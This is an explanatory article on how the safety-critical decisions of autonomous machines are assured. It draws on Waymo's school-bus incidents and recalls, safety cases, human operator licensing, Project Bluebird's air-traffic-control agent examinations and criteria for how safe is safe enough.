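# Behavioural assurance for autonomous machines that make safety-critical decisions

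## What it means to assure a machine's decisions

Behavioural assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a machine decides safely in the situations it may meet. The term also refers to the resulting justified confidence that the machine's decisions are safe in its intended use. The subject has developed alongside driverless cars, crewless ships and mobile factory robots, which make choices that a trained operator used to make, meaning someone trained, examined and licensed to make safety-critical decisions. Engineers know a good deal about showing that a car's brakes work, but showing that the car will brake when it should is a newer and harder problem.

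A driverless car makes a safety-critical decision when it approaches a stopped school bus. The Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense* requires a driver approaching from either direction to stop before reaching the bus if it is showing its warning signal, and to wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the car through, or the signal stops. Drivers on a separate roadway are exempt, but a left-turn lane down the middle does not make two roadways, according to the state Department of Public Safety's *DPS Reminds Drivers to Obey Traffic Laws, Watch For Children* (2016).

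On 12 January 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached a school bus from the opposite direction as students were boarding in Austin, on a street with a turn lane and no divider. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three others drove past the bus on its own side of the road. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove by with the bus's stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it followed, and there was no crash.

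A licence is usually what justifies trusting a human driver before they reach a school bus. To justify the same trust in that car, somebody has to produce evidence of how it behaves around school buses, both on a quiet street and when other traffic is passing and a wrong answer comes back from Michigan. They then have to argue that the evidence is enough.

### The basic terms

The evidence has to start from the car's *operating domain*, the conditions it is designed for, such as road types, weather and speeds (road standards call this the "operational design domain"). Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the standards body SAE International. NTSB investigators explain that a Level 4 system does all the driving and manages its own failures, but only in particular areas or conditions.

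Waymo can change those limits. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. It had no finished fix, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). Another fault could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving as a stopgap, according to a separate notice (NHTSA, 2026). Narrower limits mean that the cars encounter fewer floods and roadworks, but they do not make the software any better at judging them.

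A *scenario* describes a sequence of events that a machine may face, including the setting, the other parties and their actions. In one scenario, a school bus is stopped on an undivided road with its stop arms out while three cars pass it. Adding a barrier between the bus and the approaching car creates a different scenario, with a different right decision.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means checking that the requirements and the system are right for the real use. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, phrases these as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" A car that always gets out of a school bus's way may meet a stated requirement. Validation includes checking whether that requirement should ever make the car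 move while children are boarding.

*Assurance* is the wider activity that uses both. Dstl defines it as providing a compelling case that a system is trustworthy, and adds that it guarantees nothing. Some of the evidence concerns how a team built the system, and some comes from testing and using the product. Behavioural assurance relies mainly on the second kind. It also needs people who try to make the machine misbehave, since a team that finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence should grow with exposure, so a handful of machines in brief use may need less than thousands running for years.

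All of this goes into a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a factory or in a retirement home. Even if the hardware were identical, the hazards would differ, so an argument made for the factory would not carry over to the home. Regulators have begun to ask for this sort of demonstration. UN News (2026) reported that new UN rules require manufacturers of automated driving systems to show that their product poses no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring it after release.

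### Sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York describe an autonomous system as repeating a loop of four stages. It senses its surroundings, for example by measuring air pressure with a barometer. It understands them by deriving more abstract properties from the measurements, such as altitude. The measured and derived properties together form a world model, the system's picture of its situation. The system then decides on a course of action and acts, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. At the school bus, the cameras register flashing red lights, the software infers that a bus is loading children and selects "stay stopped" over "proceed", and the brakes hold.

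Separating the stages helps because failures that look the same to a bystander can begin at different stages. Late in 2025 Waymo recalled software that had let cars stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus and then set off too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software calculated that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way. The car responded correctly to the bus at first, but the software then put the courtesy of clearing the way above the legal duty to stay stopped. In the January incident in Austin, the preliminary facts suggest that the error came from outside the car, when a remote assistant gave it false information about the signals. Had the information been true, driving on would have been lawful. Whether a single word from a remote assistant should have been enough to release the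 car is still open to question, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The York group analyses each kind of error separately, using one method to find mistakes in the world model that could lead to hazardous decisions and another to find decisions that would be undesirable even given a "perfect" world model. A real fault can involve both understanding and deciding. A change in how the recalled software predicted other road users' intentions triggered the behaviour, and prediction is part of understanding. Waymo's remedy changed how the software decides, so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus.

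Behavioural assurance has most to add in decision-making. McDermid and colleagues call machine decision-making the most fundamental safety challenge, ahead of machine learning, because the machine lacks the understanding of context that people acquire as they grow up. Decisions are also harder to check than perception. An engineer can check perception against the facts, such as whether the stop arm was out, but judging a decision requires a view of what the car ought to have done, and nobody has written one down for a great many situations.

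### Safe equipment and safe operation

Machines can run without drivers when engineers keep the surroundings simple. London's Docklands Light Railway, one of the York group's examples, has physical controls that keep people off the tracks and a signalling system that governs train movements. Where engineers could not simplify the surroundings, they kept a person at the controls and divided the safety problem in two.

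The Royal Navy makes the division explicit, as Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* Equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate", and the Naval Authority certifies it. Training authorities make sure the crew can "operate safely". British roads work in much the same way, with an MOT certificate for the car and a licence for the driver. *Operating itself safely* (2025), by the same researchers, gives the example of a handgun. Certificates cover its design, calibration and maintenance, while a qualified soldier judges how and when to pull the trigger.

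This arrangement spared engineers from having to write down what good judgement is. McDermid and colleagues observe that a person driving from York to London fills in the necessary details on the way. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, point out that traditional assurance either assumes a deterministic system, which always responds to the same inputs in the same way, or relies heavily on human operators to reduce the risk. Their main example is IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, which sets safety targets according to risk and requires more evidence for higher targets. This approach suits a valve that must shut at a given pressure better than a ship that must judge when to give way.

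### "Safe to operate itself safely"

When a machine takes over a person's judgement, neither the equipment authority nor the training authority is able to assess it. Spayne and colleagues show this with the example of a fire on a warship. An automated alarm combines smoke and heat readings and looks up the response in a fixed table, and an inspector can check every row. Their imagined autonomous system also uses the position of the crew, the tactical situation and a maintenance log entry about a small fuel leak near the fire. It concludes that the engineers in the compartment can neither put the fire out nor escape in time, so it seals them in and releases the extinguishing gas, killing them to save the ship. That decision is not in a table that an inspector could check, and a human chief engineer might or might not have made it. The equipment authority cannot assess it with the usual software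 integrity ratings, and the training authority has expertise in training people but not in checking the data used to train an algorithm.

Spayne and colleagues propose a third kind of approval, for a system that is "safe to operate itself safely". It supplements the existing two, because hardware and conventional software still need certifying and the people around the machine still need training. It adds scrutiny of the training data and live monitoring of what the system does. Approval is interim at first and applies to a specific environment. It becomes full only after extensive use with consistent records of the expected results, and it can still be withdrawn. Before any of this, the buyer has to ask whether the job needs autonomy at all, given the cost. Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never qualify.

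This model describes the problem well but is unproven as a method. Its designers call it hypothetical. They refined it through 20 interviews, and most interviewees confused automated systems with autonomous ones. According to Cranfield University's project page, *Safe to operate itself safely*, workshop testing is still in progress and no policy yet exists where human and machine certification overlap.

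The recalled Waymo software also casts doubt on one premise of the proposal, that repeated good performance can build trust. The features for keeping clear of priority vehicles had been in the software for some time, but according to the recall report, they caused trouble at school buses only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed the prediction method. A good record applies to a particular version in particular surroundings, and the developer has to show how much of it still applies after an update.

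Other engineers want less change. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems but need supplementing. Barker and colleagues would extend IEC 61508 using IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report written for systems that contain AI. These positions differ less from the naval one than they appear to, since all of them keep the conventional safety case and add evidence about the parts that learn and decide.

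### Why machine decisions are hard to assure

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Much of the difficulty starts with the requirements. In a conventional project, engineers break a clear aim down into precise requirements, test the small pieces, and use the results to support claims about the whole. Dstl notes that the aims of autonomous systems are often vague and that the pieces of evidence are harder to combine. For example, "drive considerately" is harder to break down into tests than "stop within 40 metres". Even precise rules leave gaps. The Texas school-bus law is about as clear as traffic law gets, but Waymo's cars broke it because the software prioritised another reasonable goal.

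In machine learning, developers supply examples in place of rules, so the training data partly expresses the requirements. If the examples do not display the intended behaviour, the algorithm will not display it either, and it may also learn patterns that nobody wanted. Developers can make assurance easier by accepting a less capable machine. Rule-based decision-making is often more transparent and easier to verify, according to Farrell and colleagues, but learned methods typically scale better. Barker and colleagues describe a similar distinction in IEC TR 5469. Its Class 1 typically means rule-based systems that do not adapt in operation, which existing standards can handle, while its Class 2 includes such things as learned perception, which needs additional methods.

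Autonomous systems are valuable because they can respond to the unexpected, but as Dstl observes, this also makes them difficult to assure. Nobody can list everything that might happen on a public street. The York group's method, set out in the manual *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, is therefore to look for hazards scenario by scenario. It also includes a phase for what the machine does outside its operating domain, because a car that sets out in dry weather can still encounter a flood, and there may be no person on board to take over.

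The system under test also keeps changing, so Dstl advises re-testing after every change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware. Hardware matters because an onboard computer may store numbers less precisely than the machines that trained the algorithm, and because a correct decision is useless if it arrives three seconds late. Repairs are changes too, and need the same re-testing. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix in November 2025, but NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents the agency has identified happened after that date.

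Assurance follows a rough order. Developers and regulators examine how trained operators qualify, then decide how safe the machine must be. They specify where it may operate and how it must behave, build scenarios, and measure what those scenarios cover. Testing follows in simulation, on the track and on the road, along with mathematical proof where feasible and checks during operation. The developer then assembles the safety case for others to judge, and compares it with the machine's record in service. The results help determine which decisions should stay with trained operators.

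## How trained operators are judged fit, and whether machines can take the same tests

A licence is based on a small sample of behaviour. Examiners watch a candidate for between forty minutes and a few days, depending on the job, and the licence then covers years of decisions that they will never see.

| Operator | Examination | Practice before full approval | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driver (Britain) | Eyesight check, theory test with hazard-perception clips, about 40 minutes on the road | No minimum hours; learners practise with an experienced driver beside them | No routine re-test; a health declaration every three years from age 70 |
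| Airline pilot (United States) | Written and practical tests, including one for the aircraft type | Usually 1,500 flight hours, then airline flights under a check pilot | Regular medical examinations and proficiency checks |
| Air traffic controller (Britain) | Written, oral and simulator examinations | College courses, then live traffic under an instructor | Periodic competence assessments at the control centre |
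| Reactor operator (United States) | Written test, plus an operating test in the plant and on a simulator | At least five significant changes to reactivity or power, at the plant's controls or on a simulator | Operating test every year, written test at least every two years, new licence every six |

Most driving tests evaluate eyesight, knowledge of the rules and physical control of the car, according to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* They test judgement only in the traffic that candidates happen to meet. Many candidates don't encounter ice, an ambulance or a child running into the road. The examiner infers that someone who handles a roundabout sensibly will cope with those too. That inference is sometimes wrong. For example, the other vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin presumably had licensed drivers.

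Pilots face far more testing, and it continues throughout their careers. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) gives the usual interval between proficiency checks as 6 or 12 months. A weakness of scheduled checks is that pilots can revise for them. The paper also describes a 2005 experiment by Au on "memory items", the emergency steps that pilots must know by heart. Au told 16 Boeing 737 pilots from major airlines that the purpose was to design new alerting systems, so that they would not revise. Sitting in front of a poster of a flight deck, under little stress, the pilots had trouble identifying failures and choosing the right procedure, and they made mistakes in recalling the steps. According to Au, airline pilots study these items only when a check is due. Military pilots in a 1979 study had to review theirs at least three times a month and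 take a monthly test, and they could lose their flying privileges if they did poorly.

Trainers have a similar worry about tests of hand flying. A joint working group of the aviation industry and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported in 2013 that many trainers found the hand-flown exercises in recurrent checks well known and repetitive. A pilot might therefore do them well without having the underlying skill.

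Controllers take three years to train, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. NATS, which controls aircraft en route over Britain, assesses candidates for some qualities before training starts. Its *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026) describes a selection exercise in which candidates attempt a task in several short runs, talk through their thinking and get feedback between runs. Assessors watch how the candidates adapt, to judge how well each will learn as well as how well each performs on the day.

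Reactor operators come closest to facing a real emergency in an exam, because examiners can simulate equipment failures in a replica of the operators' own control room. To keep a US licence active, operators must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. But examiners can stage only a few accidents and have to infer that the crew would diagnose the rest.

### How reliable trained judgement is

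Nuclear engineers express the reliability of operators as a human error probability, the number of failures at a task divided by the number of attempts. Real accidents are too rare to supply these figures, so researchers collect them in simulators. In the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews at a simulator in Halden, Norway, dealt with a burst steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water escape from the reactor's cooling circuit. They had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it within a time limit. One crew was too slow in a straightforward version of the task, and seven were too slow in a version that added a simultaneous steam-line break and misleading instruments.

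The observed error probability was therefore about 7% in one case and 50% in the other, for the same crews with the same training. Fourteen attempts are too few to estimate either probability precisely, and the researchers made the second case hard on purpose, so it is a poor guide to how often crews fail in service. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about setting a single human score for a machine to beat, because that score depends heavily on which situations go into it.

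Airlines can also assess pilots on ordinary flights. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer records the threats a crew meets, the errors it makes and how it deals with them. The FAA working group drew on audits of 9,155 flights worldwide. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight computer.

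Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) note in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of cases, and that some people use this figure to argue for reducing or removing the human role. They object that airlines collect a great deal of data on failures but hardly any on the behaviour behind routine success, so designers work from a small and unrepresentative sample.

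The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, has tried to estimate how many successful interventions by pilots go unrecorded. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) starts from worldwide jet records for 2007 to 2016, which contain about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there are roughly 786,000 successful flights for each accident involving human error. Pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights, so the union estimates that they intervene more than 157,000 times for each such accident.

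The arithmetic is correct, but the total is easy to misread. The 20% is the share of flights on which an observer recorded a malfunction as a threat. Nobody established how many of those flights would have ended badly if the pilots had done nothing, and with modern aircraft it is probably very few. The union also has an interest in keeping pilots on the flight deck. The audits do establish that pilots routinely handle faults and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. A machine that replaced them would have to do this work, which accident reports don't list.

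The audits also recorded many decisions about whether to land from an "unstabilised" approach, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise out of limits shortly before landing. Airlines generally tell crews to break off such an approach and go around, but in the audits crews landed from 97% of them. The landing was safe and within all limits in 87% of cases, and safe but with some limit exceeded, such as touching down slightly long, in another 10%. Of the few crews that did go around, 98% exceeded some limit while doing so, for example by flying too fast for the flap setting. The pilots who landed did well judged by results, but by the usual rule crews made the wrong decision nearly every time. An engineer who wants a machine to decide "like a good pilot" therefore has to choose whether to judge it by results or by the rule.

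Trained judgement also fails. The working group reviewed 26 accident reports, of which more than 60% identified a manual handling error. In roughly a quarter, the pilots had been overconfident in their automated systems. The group selected accidents involving flight-path management, so these rates don't describe aviation as a whole. It also reviewed 20 major incidents that did not become accidents. Malfunctions were a threat in over half of them, and the pilots contained the danger, in many cases without an applicable checklist.

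The best-known rescue of this kind took place in January 2009, when birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 and the captain landed on the Hudson River. NTSB investigators concluded that the decision to land on the river gave the people on board their best chance of surviving. They also credited the aircraft's automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle to the air. No examiner had tested the captain on ditching in a river after losing both engines at low altitude. The captain's licence, checks and long career still made it reasonable to expect a sound decision, and that expectation is the hardest part of a licence to transfer to a machine.

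### A driving test for machines

*Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2015) argues that self-driving cars should pass a test, as people do. Sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so performance on the road will differ too, just as it does among people. The cars of the time sensed poorly in bad weather, had not been thoroughly tested in conditions such as snow, and made mistakes even on clear days. They could fail to recognise hazards such as downed power lines and flooded roads, and on rare occasions they would face ethical dilemmas. Some of these concerns are now dated, since Waymo carries passengers without a driver, but its 2026 recall over standing water shows that flooded roads are still a problem.

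Sivak and Schoettle did not think that machines should get the graduated licences that many places give to teenagers. Those licences are based on the idea that new drivers who practise in easy conditions get better at driving in general. They argued that a car either has the hardware and software for a situation or lacks them, and that experience elsewhere will not help. They made an exception for a car that its manufacturer trusted everywhere except, for example, at night and in snow. The car could take a test for the conditions it could handle and receive a provisional licence, then take the unrestricted test after an upgrade. Companies now use operating domains in a similar way.

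The all-or-nothing premise has held up less well. An examiner who watched Waymo's recalled software stop correctly for a school bus could have passed it without detecting the fault that made it drive on too soon.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's test centre for autonomous vehicles, took up the idea again in 2024. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports his call for a national test in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government investigates after serious incidents. A car would have to show basic competence in the traffic situations where its maker wants to use it. Liu's examples are turning left at a junction without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign, and detecting and yielding to a small pedestrian. He says that Europe and China already require basic third-party tests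 for such cars, and that a company ready for large-scale deployment should find a basic test easy.

Liu's centre runs Mcity, a mock town with a traffic light and a roundabout, which companies and the government use for tests. Mcity's own safety assessment programme pairs a licence-style test of basic skills with a longer test of "driving intelligence" in more varied traffic.

The usual objection to giving automated cars a human driving test is that a licence also requires a minimum age. A 12-year-old cannot get one, however well they drive, because society also wants drivers to be mature enough to notice when something is wrong, keep out of danger, allow for other people's lapses and improvise when something strange happens. (British road law has a similar idea in its "competent and careful" driver.) The examiner does not test for most of this and hardly needs to, because candidates have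 gained at least some of it from sixteen or more years of ordinary life. New software has no such experience behind it, so the same forty-minute test reveals much less about it. Critics who make this objection want evidence of rigorous engineering to take the place of age, and they want it before the car takes any test.

Liu's proposal withstands this criticism better than a stronger one would, because Liu presents the test as a minimum and concedes that no test could prevent all crashes. A car that fails to yield to a small pedestrian should not be on the road, however good its engineering records are. The critics agree that a crash during a test can prove a car unsafe, but they reject the idea that passing proves it safe. Liu does not need to claim that passing proves safety to defend a test that keeps out the worst cars.

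Machines can also take much longer tests than people can. A learner gets one short drive because examiners' time is scarce, but a developer can put the same software through thousands of drives. The result applies to every car that runs the software, but those cars also share any fault the examiners miss. The result lasts only until the next software update, whereas a person who passes stays much the same driver.

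Testing a car on more drives does not answer the objection about maturity if examiners score only whether it got through each one. They would need to judge how the car decides, and to spot bad decisions that happened to turn out well. Air traffic control instructors already assess trainees this way, and since 2025 they have assessed machines this way too.

### Project Bluebird's examination

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a "digital twin" of British airspace, a simulation in which AI agents can control aircraft without endangering real ones. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) argues that fifty years of research on automating air traffic control have produced little that controllers can use, partly because researchers simplified the task to suit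 their methods. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues instead adopt the task used at the college where NATS trains its controllers, and call the result Machine Basic Training.

The human version, the Area Basic course, lasts five months. Trainees study subjects such as weather, law and aircraft performance in a classroom and control air traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional sector named Medway, giving spoken instructions to someone who plays the pilots. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and "human factors", which includes attitude to training and resilience after mistakes. The syllabus is based on UK regulations, and 39 of its objectives require a practical assessment.

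Over a year and 15 workshops, working controllers and instructors helped the researchers decide which objectives a machine should meet. They kept most of the objectives for safety, controlling and planning, but only some of those for coordination. They left out human factors and nearly all of communication, so an agent sends its instructions through a software interface instead of speaking. The agent's task is also easier because the system fills in the flight strips that trainees write by hand, the agreements with neighbouring sectors are already in place, and the researchers can switch off the wind.

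Agents may practise on the 30 or so training exercises as often as their developers like, but the team holds back the examination exercises, as the college does with its trainees. An examination consists of three thirty-minute simulations. An instructor watches, writes a report and grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considers the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The examination has no fixed pass mark. A candidate will probably not fail for a small isolated error, but may fail for a pattern of errors. To pass, the candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency.

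Two prototypes have taken the examination. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials, expert interviews and instructors' comments. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths using an optimisation algorithm that generates candidate plans and improves them step by step.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
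| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither Falcon nor Hawk has passed. Falcon did not get full marks for safety, even though it kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically in every exercise, as trainees must. A computer that counted only losses of separation would have given it full marks. Hawk's assessor also found that it had maintained separation throughout, but listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation. Controllers learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. For example, when one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another, a trainee can keep them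 safely apart for as long as necessary by clearing the first only to a level 1,000 feet below the second. A trainee who clears it all the way up because they expect the two to miss each other will lose marks, even though they may well be right.

This assessment depends heavily on the instructors' opinions, so Carvell and colleagues tested how well instructors agreed with each other. They replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors marked each one independently. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, and the instructors were as consistent about machines as about people. They still disagreed enough that a borderline candidate could pass with one set of instructors and fail with another. Having an assessor review three written reports should reduce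 that risk, though the experiment did not measure by how much.

The team also had to show that moving the exercises into the digital twin had not changed them. They fed the trainees' instructions from 46 recorded college simulations into the twin and compared the flight paths. In the three examination exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their paths in the college simulations, and the team checked the rest by hand.

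In January the assessor complained that Hawk planned for the short term without always taking account of the overall situation, and that some aircraft missed their exit levels. In response, its developers changed its logic to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and by August both problems had gone. Carvell and colleagues mention only three examination exercises, so Hawk was probably tested on the same ones both times, and its developers had detailed notes on the first attempt before the second. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those exercises.

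In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for the trade body of air traffic service providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gives another reason for the January failures. The team had to limit how far ahead one of the agents could plan so that it could keep up with a real-time exam, and its long-term planning suffered. Cannon blames limited processing power and considers the underlying design sound. That may be so, but controllers also have to decide in real time, and the examiners were right to mark the agent on its performance in the exam.

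### What a pass would show

If an agent passed, instructors would have judged it competent at the fundamentals of one kind of air traffic control, in a fictional sector, on parts of four of the six competencies they expect of a beginner. A human trainee at that stage still faces harder courses and then live traffic under an instructor before qualifying. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) therefore treats the training scenarios as a complement to broader testing on real traffic data, and the project also plans a live "shadow" trial.

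A pass would also support fewer inferences about a machine than about a person. An instructor who sees a trainee take criticism well and do better on the next run learns something about how that trainee will handle the next ten years, whereas Hawk did better because people rewrote it. The researchers left out the human-factors grade, which they intend to adapt for machines later and which is the part of the examination closest to the maturity in the driving-test debate.

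A test can also reward the wrong thing. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models as controllers in realistic exchanges with pilots. The researchers scored the replies for overlap with a real controller's words, and also used an automated judge, which they checked against human ratings of 180 replies. Giving the models a worked transcript made eight of the nine sound more like the controller but did not raise the judge's scores. The models had picked up the style of the job without getting better at the decisions. The overlap score also penalises good instructions that differ from the one the controller gave.

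Bluebird's instructors are less likely to be misled by style, but they can judge only what they see an agent do. They can ask a human trainee "why did you do that?" and learn whether a good decision came from good reasoning. Hawk's developers could at least trace the rule it followed. An agent that learned by trial and error may have no answer that an instructor could use. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, explores this problem by imagining that such an agent has passed and is now advising a controller on live traffic. The agent had complete, tidy data in the simulator, but real radar feeds can be late or have gaps, and neither the agent nor the controller might notice. The case study also points out that Britain has no established regulatory route for putting such an agent to work, so passing would not yet qualify it for use.

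## Deciding how safe is safe enough

Project Bluebird's assessors judge each agent without a fixed pass mark. But a company that wants to run thousands of driverless cars needs an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk or standard of behaviour that it must show the cars meet.

Zero risk won't work as a safety criterion. Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and call a system safe when the remaining risk is acceptable. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, found that German law is muddled on this point. One clause of the regulation on driverless vehicles forbids them to endanger life and limb. Taken literally, that would ban them, since any car that moves among people endangers them a little. Another clause requires only that they add no significant danger to that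 of ordinary local traffic, and a third requires tests to show that they are safer than human-driven cars. A manufacturer can't tell whether it has to match human drivers, beat them or never hurt anyone.

### The main kinds of criterion

Aircraft engineers often work to a maximum failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out what such a limit might mean on the road. All three worked for Mobileye, which develops driving systems. They assumed an average speed of 30 mph and a human record equivalent to one death per 30 million miles. Multiplying the rate per mile by the speed gives the rate per hour:

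(1 death ÷ 30,000,000 miles) × 30 miles per hour = 1 death per 1,000,000 hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour

They then assumed that society would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer, which sets the limit at 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, or one per 30 billion miles. They based the factor of a thousand on airbags and aviation, where they put the chance of a wing spontaneously coming off in flight at 10⁻⁹.

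Their starting figure is rough. US government statistics show about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 2.8 million hours at 30 mph, so the proposed limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is actually about 360 times lower than the death rate for American drivers. Because the limit is set per hour, it is also stricter per mile at higher speeds. It allows one death per 60 billion miles on a freeway at 60 mph, which is four times as strict as the one per 15 billion it allows in city traffic at 15 mph.

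A fixed rate doesn't depend on how well people drive, and engineers can divide it among the parts of a system. But it suits hardware better than decisions, because the rate of decision errors depends on the situation, as it did for the reactor crews at Halden. Demonstrating a very low limit by driving is also impractical, since the developer would need to drive at least 30 billion miles and start again after changing the planning software.

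Comparing the machine with the average human at least ties the criterion to a danger the public already lives with. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) took this approach, defining unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. But the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Crashes involving a drunk driver account for about 30% of US road deaths. Excluding those deaths, while keeping nearly all the miles, would change Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' human benchmark from one death per 30 million miles to one per 43 million.

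A safety standard can compare automated vehicles with careful human drivers rather than with all drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". This is closer to what most people would want from a stranger driving their children. But nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers as a group, so someone has to decide what a careful driver would do.

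British railways use a different kind of criterion. *Goal-Based Regulation*, by a consultant at the security firm NCC Group, explains that operators have had to show since the 1990s that they keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A company therefore has to keep improving after it has beaten a benchmark. If a cheap software change would prevent more injuries, the company must make it, however good its record already is. But the test depends on arguments about cost, which the company usually understands better than the regulator. It also doesn't settle whether the activity should go ahead at all, so British regulators combine it with an upper limit on tolerable risk.

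Finally, a regulator can require the machine to follow behavioural rules. In Germany, driverless vehicles at junctions must stay more than three seconds from a collision unless their makers justify the exception with a systematic safety evaluation. The British act requires an "acceptably low risk" of traffic offences. An inspector can check compliance with a rule on a single drive, before anyone gets hurt. But a car can obey every rule and still hit someone, and rules sometimes conflict. German law requires driverless vehicles to be able to comply with traffic rules by themselves, and Nolte and colleagues warn that on a literal reading a vehicle could lose its permit over a single violation. A human driver who broke a rule in the same situation could appeal to the general duty of care and consideration, though often only in court.

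Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer rules to statistics. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model expresses the legal duty of care as mathematical rules, under which a car must never cause an accident and must allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They calculate that a developer using the model could demonstrate 10⁻⁹ with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of the billion hours a purely statistical demonstration would take. This reduction depends on separate sensing systems failing independently and on regulators choosing sensible values for the model's parameters, such as how much carelessness in others counts as reasonable.

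### The "competent and careful human driver"

The UN rules that UN News reported in June 2026 require an automated driving system to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One version of the rules, UN Regulation 185, will provide for formal approval of vehicles. According to the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's parties, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

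The rules negotiated at UNECE, a UN commission, don't define "safe enough" with a number. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained at a meeting that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers therefore need to know what to measure. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that would recognise two ways of applying the standard, one using a reference driver and the other looking at behaviour (UK, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

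A later draft, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, keeps both without presuming that either is better. It treats the careful driver as a general comparator that doesn't favour any technology. Manufacturers may combine approaches, but should explain how they apply the standard and allow for national differences. The UN vehicle forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

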